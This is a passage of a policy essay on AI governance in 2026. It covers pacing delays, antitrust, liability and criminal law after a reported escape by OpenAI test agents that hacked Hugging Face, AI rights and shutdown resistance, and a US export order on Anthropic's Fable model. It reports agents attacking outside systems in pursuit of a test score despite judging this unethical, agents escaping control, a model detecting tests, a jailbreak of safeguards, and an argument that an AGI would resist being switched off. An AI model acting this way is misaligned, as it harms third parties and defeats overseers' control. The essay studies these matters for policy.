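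The evaluators' independence is another difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires them to hold no equity in the company they assess. The American Conservative argues that other ties remain. It reports that METR receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but they give it free use of their models.

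METR's conduct so far does not suggest that it is protecting Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up and said the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He described METR's assessment as separate from the embedded programme, so the assessment is only indirect evidence of how that programme will work.

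### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the decision, and smaller experiments continued. The delay is probably the clearest example so far of a leading company slowing down by choice.

In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The estimate comes from a forecasting model, but there are good reasons to expect a small effect.

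One problem with a company delaying alone is that its rivals keep working. Suppose Anthropic would have reached some dangerous ability 10 days before its closest competitor. If it delays by 42 days, the competitor gets there first, and the world reaches the ability only 10 days later than it would have. In general, if the leading company is L days ahead and delays by d days, the ability first arrives later by whichever of L and d is smaller. If a company that would have come second delays, the ability first arrives no later. If every leading company delayed by 42 days, it would arrive 42 days later.

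The delay also leaves much of Anthropic's own progress unaffected. METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. AI-assisted research can continue while the large training run is on hold, so training of the next model may start later but use better methods.

A company that pauses alone will probably fall further behind as AI does more of the research. 80,000 Hours points out that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI systems could do all of its research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, they might do several months' worth in that time. In either case, the pause would not stop anyone else.

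The delay may do more good indirectly. Six weeks of security work could prevent an accident at Anthropic, whatever other companies do. If Amodei is right about the race to the top, rivals may also feel some pressure to do the same.

### The law against agreeing to slow down

A joint delay would gain far more time than a single company's, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways. They condemn some types, including price fixing and limits on output, regardless of their effect. For others they apply the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

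A promise among competitors to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like a limit on output. Holland & Knight think a court that saw it that way would be unlikely to accept a safety justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous construction.

The legal risk therefore depends on the form of the agreement. Companies would face less risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable, but then none would have promised to slow down. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research, offers only partial protection. OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people faces the same difficulty.

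Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions so that competing companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, answered such proposals on 30 September with "no, no, no" (MeriTalk). He objected that executives who warn of an existential threat also want permission to collaborate and to help write their own rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The American Conservative expects pacing to create a cartel that protects Anthropic from newer competitors.

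It is reasonable to be suspicious of a joint slowdown, which would spare the leading companies some of the cost of racing one another while preserving their lead over everyone else. Executives who may legally discuss training schedules could also easily start discussing prices. But without any antitrust exemption, companies can legally make only delays that gain a few days.

Congress could avoid the choice by setting the limits itself, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring with one another. It could also grant a narrow exemption that covers only safety limits, requires an official to attend the companies' discussions, makes the terms public and expires on a fixed date. Hawley prefers to leave the companies as competitors and make them pay for the harm their agents do.

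## Liability and criminal law after harm is done

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, requires neither a licensing agency nor a forecast of what the next model will do. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it usually knows the cheapest way to do so. McGinnis relied on existing law when he argued against the agency Altman proposed, although he concedes in his Law & Liberty essay that no existing law addresses loss of control. How much that gap matters depends on how much of the resulting harm ordinary liability rules would cover.

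### Harms that ordinary law already covers

As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. For example, an employer who turns down applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program does the sorting. The program's supplier may be liable too. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company selling AI hiring software could be liable as the employer's agent.

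Fraud is similar, since a swindler who has a chatbot write the emails commits the same crime as one who writes them himself. A draft bill from June 2026 would double the fines for the existing offences of mail, wire and bank fraud when the criminal uses AI (ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026)).

Companies have also had little success blaming their software. Air Canada argued in 2024 that its website's chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for the wrong answer it gave a customer. The tribunal held the airline responsible for that answer. Dickinson Wright notes that American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so a business can't claim that its AI acted on its own.

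The law on defective products is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims go forward. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, before a judge or jury had decided whether the chatbot was defective.

By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity by a user who later carried out a school shooting (AFP's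 *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)).

### What a victim has to prove

Someone harmed by an AI system that escaped its overseers could try several kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the victim must prove | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and this caused the injury | Nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are |
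| Strict liability | An unusually dangerous activity caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous | Courts have not yet put AI development in this category |
| Product liability | A defective product, or one sold without proper warnings, caused the injury | The victim may have to show that a safer design was feasible |

Negligence turns on whether a precaution was worth taking. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

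    B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose better isolation and monitoring for a dangerous test would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $500 million breach from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The precaution prevents an expected $4 million of harm (0.8 percent of $500 million), so a company that skips it is negligent. If it would only cut the chance to 0.7 percent, the expected saving is $1.5 million and the company may skip it.

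Accident records can show which figure is closer for a car or a ladder, but there are no such records for a model with new abilities. The people best placed to guess work for the defendant, so a victim would have to obtain their notes through the court and then find experts to contradict them.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thought these problems would make it quite difficult for Hugging Face to win. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, he pointed out that a company is automatically liable when an employee breaks into a rival's computers on the job, but not when an AI agent does, since the agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's own staff were careless. Its best argument would be that they should not have relaxed the models' safeguards, but there are good reasons to test a less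 restricted model.

Weil was writing in July, days after OpenAI identified its agents. By late August the company had disclosed that staff saw warning signs in May and June and let the tests continue, which makes a claim of carelessness considerably stronger. Later victims will also find it easier to show that a company should have foreseen the danger. The law professor Ryan Calo said that this "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

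One proposal, in an article summarised by the Institute for Law & AI, is to relax the foreseeability requirement in victims' favour, on the grounds that AI systems are unpredictable because their developers chose accuracy and efficiency over interpretability. That reasoning is fair where a simpler program would have done the job, but less fair for frontier models. Nobody knows how to build an equally capable model that is also interpretable, so the developers' real choice was whether to build one at all.

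Strict liability avoids most of these disputes. People who blast with explosives or keep wild animals must pay for the damage they cause however careful they were, because the activity stays dangerous even when they do everything right. Weil would put frontier AI development in the same category. OpenAI had trained its models to follow rules against such conduct and had tried to isolate them. He considers those precautions "not obviously careless", yet they failed. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would similarly make the developer pay if an AI system does something for which a human would be liable, and no user or intermediary intended it or was careless.

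Strict liability could also discourage useful work. A developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit, because much of the value of a new medicine or a repaired security flaw goes to people who never pay the developer. Explosives raise this problem much less, because the builder who needs the hole usually pays for the blasting. This objection is stronger against making developers pay for every bad answer than against making them pay when a model breaks into someone's computers.

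The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would make product liability law easier to use against AI harms. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, it would define AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design, missing warnings or broken promises. Victims could rely on circumstantial evidence if defects ordinarily cause that kind of harm. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. That could matter a great deal to businesses, because Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider now makes its customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

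Even a broad product liability law might not cover an accident during testing, because product liability traditionally applies to things a company sells or distributes. Most of the agents in the July breach ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

### Why damages deter less as the harm grows

However good the courts are, a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but bankruptcy limits the company's loss to $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $10 billion. Spending $30 billion to remove the risk would therefore benefit society but leave the company's shareholders worse off.

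After human extinction, there would be no plaintiff to sue the company and no court to make it pay damages. Liability therefore deters best when the harm is moderate and the victim is easy to identify, and it is weakest against the catastrophes that motivate the case for restraint.

Compulsory insurance would help with harms somewhat larger than a company could pay for. An insurer would have a reason to inspect the company's precautions and charge more for poor ones. Weil wants the requirement to begin when a company starts using a model internally, or earlier, since the July breach happened before any release. Experts at a panel in October discussed modelling the insurance on the Price-Anderson Act, which sets up insurance for American nuclear power plants (Keith (2026), in *Panel*). They warned that AI risks change too quickly to price easily and that different companies' systems may share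 the same weaknesses. Insurers depend on most customers not claiming at once, and a shared flaw could make many AI systems fail in the same week.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for risks that no one can insure before a catastrophe happens. When a company causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, he thinks courts should consider punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, and scale them to the uninsurable risk the company took.

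Suppose each test of a dangerous model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe that nobody could pay for. The expected cost is $10 million per test. If one test in a hundred causes a small breach that leads to a successful lawsuit, the company would have to pay $1 billion per lawsuit to bear the full expected cost ($10 million divided by 0.01). It would then be willing to spend several million dollars making each test safer.

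The proposal is the most promising way to make liability work for catastrophes, because it does not require anyone to sue after one. But American law leaves little room for awards of that size. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the victim's losses were $10 million, that would usually limit punitive damages to about $90 million, less than a tenth of what the calculation calls for. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil's own view is that OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless.

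A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil accepts that the risk in July may have been small, since all his evidence suggested that the models were only pursuing a better score. If one expert put the chance at one in a million and another at one in a billion, the right award would be $1 billion by the first estimate or $1 million by the second.

Large awards could also lead companies to hide their near misses. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack but couldn't tell whose model was responsible until OpenAI came forward. A company that expected to pay $1 billion for coming forward might not look as hard for the cause. Courts or legislators could reduce this problem by lowering awards against companies that report an accident promptly and raising them against those that conceal one. An award also requires someone to sue,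 and Hugging Face's chief executive said on 31 July that his company would not take legal action at that time.

### What hacking law requires about intent

The security expert Bruce Schneier asked in August why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) compared the breach with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a program that copied itself between computers and disrupted much of the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had not meant to cause the damage.

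The Act generally punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization, which weakens the comparison. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and released it deliberately, so he intended the access even if he did not intend the result. OpenAI's staff told their agents to attack targets inside a test environment, and no one at OpenAI is known to have wanted them to enter Hugging Face.

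The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), in an analysis republished as Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), suggests that a prosecutor could use the Act's recklessness clause against a company that switched off a hacking model's safeguards while leaving it a route to the internet. But the clause covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then recklessly causes damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that a person intended the access.

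In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, partly answered the question of whether the agents' own intent could count. Amazon had told the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent off Amazon's website, but Perplexity continued to let customers send it there. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court held that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing", and rejected an order that had blocked Perplexity's tool. The obvious candidate for that person is the customer who asked the agent to buy something, but nobody asked for the access at Hugging Face.

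Calo thought a criminal case was unlikely to succeed. Techdirt describes a general consensus that violations of the Act are unlikely here and adds that the breach did little damage compared with the worm. Politics may also affect whether prosecutors bring charges. Schneier thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, and TechCrunch, which Techdirt quotes, found it plausible that prosecutors would then be keener to file charges. Trump's executive order of 2 June had told the attorney general to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent, which is missing here. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that no one had brought criminal charges over the breach by 13 October.

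### The lawsuits over the breach

Civil cases have moved faster. On 29 September a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) describes it as apparently the first suit over the incident. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted because somebody should and Hugging Face would not. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI's technology from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

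LASST's lawsuit faces two obstacles. First, the state hacking law it relies on also prohibits intentional access, so intent is again a problem. Second, LASST is suing under California's unfair competition law, which normally requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. The case could therefore fail before a judge considers what OpenAI did.

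Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further, suing both OpenAI and Altman personally. He asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar them from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails" (National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026)). If a judge agreed, OpenAI would need outside approval for its next model, much as it would under a licensing law, but no legislature would have voted on the requirement.

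California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His suit is probably the strongest of the three because it depends less on anyone's intent to hack. He claims that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, which would violate the unfair competition law, and that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference that affects a whole community. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

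The size of the fines depends on what counts as one violation. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. Eighty violations would cost them $400,000 together, while 17,000, one for each recorded event in the attack, would cost $85 million. A company of OpenAI's size could easily pay either sum. The suit's more important demands are that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profit from the unlawful ones.

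OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness but a poor legal defence. In 1932, Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, even though few other tugboats had them, because a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI's reply may even help the state, since it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when all the major laboratories have found it.

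### Hawley's proposal

To address the problem of intent, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Hawley wants AI companies to follow the rule "if you break it, you pay for it", MeriTalk reported. He takes no position on whether AI threatens humanity, but he complains that executives warn of the end of the world and then avoid blame for smaller disasters.

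MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the main changes the bill would make to the federal hacking law.

| Who | When they would be liable |
|---|---|
| Operators, who run an AI agent | They knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss |
| Developers, who build it | They knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |

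Developers would face criminal charges and civil claims, and federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. If this had been the law in July, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they hacked. A prosecutor would not have needed to prove that any employee wanted to break into Hugging Face. The case would have depended on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, the same question that makes negligence hard to prove.

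That standard is low for a crime. Serious offences usually require at least recklessness, meaning that the accused knew of a risk and ignored it, but a developer who merely had "reason to know" may never have thought of it. The rule for operators is odd because it seems to require recklessness by the agent, and courts have no experience of deciding whether software was reckless. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee that current law is hard to apply to hacks no human intended (葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). That is a good reason to change the law, but a civil penalty would fill much of the gap without imprisoning anyone for an oversight.

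The threat of prison, unlike the threat of damages, doesn't shrink when the harm exceeds the company's value. An executive can still go to prison even if the company could pay only a tenth of a catastrophe's cost. Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". That threat would still mean little if no courts survived the catastrophe.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) opposes the bill because heavy penalties would slow American companies in their race with China. It also argues that only the people who commit a crime should answer for it, and compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison works when a criminal directs an AI agent, but it fails for the July breach, where the AI acted without a criminal directing it.

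Other senators at the hearing on 30 September wanted more than promises. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said companies could stop being "morally bound" by the White House accord (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). But several Republicans stressed competition with China, and RedState did not expect the bill to advance before the new Congress meets in January.

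### Whether existing law makes conflict more likely

All these proposals punish people for what AI systems do. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think this will stop working once AGI can act without human oversight. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that current law makes matters worse, because it treats an AI system as its owner's property and so backs the owner's decision to switch it off or retrain it. They expect owners to want to do this even to a partly misaligned system, since a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement with an 80 percent overlap. A system that understands this has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down, and each side comes to expect an attack.

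They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game as the race between two countries when AI is fairly safe. The numbers below are illustrative.

| People | AGI | Value to people | Value to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Keeps the peace | 60 | 60 |
| Attack | Keeps the peace | 80 | 0 |
| Keep the peace | Attacks | 0 | 80 |
| Attack | Attacks | 20 | 20 |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (80 against 60) or attacks (20 against 0). Both therefore attack and end up with 20 each, although peace would have given them 60 each.

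Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, explain why the obvious legal remedies fail. Threatening to punish an AGI adds no deterrence if it already expects people to switch it off. An AGI would find a legal right not to be switched off hard to trust, because people could revoke it as AI became more capable. Such a right would also make the AGI better off only by making people worse off. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, since a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

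Their remedy is to let AGIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs, as companies can. People might offer computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. No single deal would be worth a war, and each would leave both sides a little richer. If the expected gains from trade are worth G to each side, peace is worth 60 + G. Peace is then the better choice for either side when the chance that the other will keep it is above

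    20 / G

With G at 50, each side needs to think peace at least 40 percent likely. With G at 25, the threshold rises to 80 percent, and below 20 the remedy fails completely. Even large gains from trade do not make peace certain, because each side still does better by attacking if it expects an attack.

Property would also give an AGI something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that fines could then deter it, so the law could forbid it to buy weapons or improve its own mind. They leave out political rights such as voting, which they think would do little for safety.

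Salib and Goldstein use the principle of comparative advantage to answer critics who expect human labour to become worthless, leaving humans nothing to trade. Suppose an AGI can do $1,000 of research or check 20 invoices in an hour, while a person can check 10. Each invoice the AGI checks costs it $50 in lost research, so it gains by paying a person less than $50 per invoice, even though it checks them twice as fast. The person could earn up to $500 an hour.

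This reply assumes the AGI's time is scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for $2 an hour, each invoice would cost it 10 cents, and the person's hour of work would be worth at most $1. Trade would still be possible, but G might be far too small to keep the peace. The AGI might also get more from the land and electricity people use than from anything they could sell it. In the game, if a successful attack on peaceful people were worth 120 to the AGI, it would do better to attack even with G at 50, because peace would be worth only 110.

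Rights could also help a misaligned AGI become powerful by letting it earn money, hire people and buy computers. Salib and Goldstein call this a serious concern but think it less likely than it seems, because the incentive to trade lasts as long as people have a comparative advantage. That answer is no stronger than the argument about invoices. Their stronger point is that the law cannot influence an AGI that doesn't have any rights.

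It is also unclear who would hold the rights. A company is a single legal person, but hundreds of agents, most of them copies of one model, attacked Hugging Face. If one copy signed a contract and another broke it, a court would have to decide whether they were the same party. The July agents were also pursuing a higher score on a test, and offering them that score in exchange for peaceful behavior would have defeated the purpose of the test. The proposal makes more sense for future systems with lasting goals than for the agents of 2026.

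### AI that obeys the law

Developers could instead build AI agents that refuse to break the law, whether a user orders them to or they find an illegal shortcut themselves. Supporters call this law-following AI, and some want governments to require it for certain uses. The agent would refuse before any harm was done, so this protection would not depend on whether the company could pay damages.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* observes that soldiers and civil servants may refuse an illegal order, partly because they fear prosecution. An AI system that replaced them would not fear prosecution, so an official who wanted to abuse power would meet less resistance unless developers had trained the system to refuse such orders.

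Training a system to obey the law is part of the alignment problem, and nobody can yet do it reliably. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and went ahead anyway. A developer would have to train the system to put obeying the law ahead of its score, then check that it still did so in situations the training didn't cover.

A perfectly law-abiding AI system could still do harm that no law forbids. The article supports law-following AI but acknowledges that the law will always have gaps and that "clever AIs will be good at finding them". Hacking law already has such a gap. If only a person can "access" a computer and only intentional access is a crime, an agent that broke into a hospital's network without being asked could reason that no one had committed an offence. Developers could close this gap by telling the agent to avoid anything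 that would be illegal if a human did it, the same principle that the Rhode Island and New York bills use for liability. Other gaps would remain, because legislators write laws for people, who are slow, few in number, and usually able to see only one or two loopholes at a time.

The author would therefore also want an AI system to have good character, so that it behaves decently in situations the law doesn't cover. A statute can't define good character, but legislators judge it whenever they question a nominee for high office. The article proposes that Congress similarly examine each AI system and its test results before approving it for sensitive government work. Such examinations may be unreliable, however, because a nominee can flatter a committee for a day or two, and OpenAI's Astra could often tell when it was being tested.

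## Emergency powers and constitutional limits in existing law

Officials already have some powers they can use immediately, whereas lawsuits come after the harm and new statutes take years. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used one of these powers to remove a frontier model from public use for more than two weeks.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not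 check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

### A license requirement for one company

The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers civilian technology that a foreign military could also use. Officials usually list the items that need an export license. They can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company confidentially that it now needs a license for something that previously required none. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

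The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, which are described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a provision of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows officials to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

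If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Ohio, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, unless the engineer is a lawful permanent resident of the United States. This rule explains how an export order could apply to Anthropic's staff in California. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

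### The argument about the danger

Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain why this risk was urgent. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the weakness made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sets out this account and Anthropic's reply in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Lawfare, 2026).

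Anthropic replied that the researchers had found only a few minor, already known software flaws. It said that applying the same standard to everyone, and recalling models for such narrow weaknesses, would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can make safeguards perfect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the researchers' single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but most of those models were on public sale, so the government could have repeated the test.

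A group of cybersecurity experts made a similar argument in an open letter to the government. According to keepingpacenews's *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, they warned that the order weakened American defenders but did little to hinder attackers, who could use other models.

The dispute was partly about what should trigger a restriction. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes controls on any dangerous ability from controls only on abilities that adversaries can't already get elsewhere. Controls on any dangerous ability may restrict nearly every frontier model, but if officials wait for proof that an ability is new, they may act after it has spread irreversibly. Anthropic's evidence answers the narrower test well. It is less complete if officials feared that the same weakness would soon expose something worse, but they never published such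 an argument.

Members of Congress wanted an explanation for the order. In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they wrote that the order seemed to be a significant new use of export powers and raised important questions for the whole industry. A news report that Liccardo's office reposted noted that the government had given no official explanation and that the order had shaken foreign customers' trust in American AI.

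On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised officials earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

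### Whether using a model is an export

The legal case for the order depends on what Anthropic was allegedly exporting. Rozenshtein thinks the most natural answer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so customers never receive them. A control on weights would therefore apply to some foreign employees and to almost none of the company's users.

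The government could argue instead that the model's answers are the export. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help build.

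A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. The department also said, in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power, although legislators sometimes confirm powers that officials already have.

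The government's best reply is that people can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, could make access to a model nearly as useful as the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Skilled engineers can sometimes do this laborious work, yet the deemed-export rule excludes the version that runs. If handing over that version isn't a release, letting a model answer questions probably isn't one either.

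The order was also much broader than the regulation it cited. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

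Rozenshtein still finds the government's authority plausible on its face. That seems right for model weights and perhaps for some dangerous answers, but the critics have the better argument about ordinary use. Sanctions law might not have been a safer basis, because Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", which could include a model's answers.

### Acting without a hearing

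Anthropic had no formal chance to answer the evidence before the order took effect, and says the government had described the weakness to it only verbally. Just Security observes that neither the industry nor the public could learn what the threat was, whether other models shared it, or why officials had singled out Anthropic. Rival developers that wanted to avoid a similar order had no published standard to meet.

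A separate dispute between Anthropic and the government shows how courts might view the lack of a hearing. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which threatened its business with the government and military contractors.

Anthropic won the first case in August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, found that officials had breached the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising them. It also found that they had breached due process, the right to fair procedure before the government takes something away. Officials had feared that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military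 operation, but they later produced no evidence that it could. The judge thought the company would readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if they had asked. The government may act before a hearing in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group could otherwise move its money, but a general appeal to national security is not enough.

In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the second law by two votes to one, rejecting Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law in the California case defines the risk as coming from an "adversary", whereas the second law covers manipulation of a product by "any person". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude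 to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

Neither court considered export controls, and their rulings together leave it unclear how much warning officials must give an AI company. The government would have a stronger case for urgency over a weakness that criminals might exploit that night than over a contract dispute. But urgency justifies only a short delay in hearing the company's side, and the order on Fable lasted 18 days.

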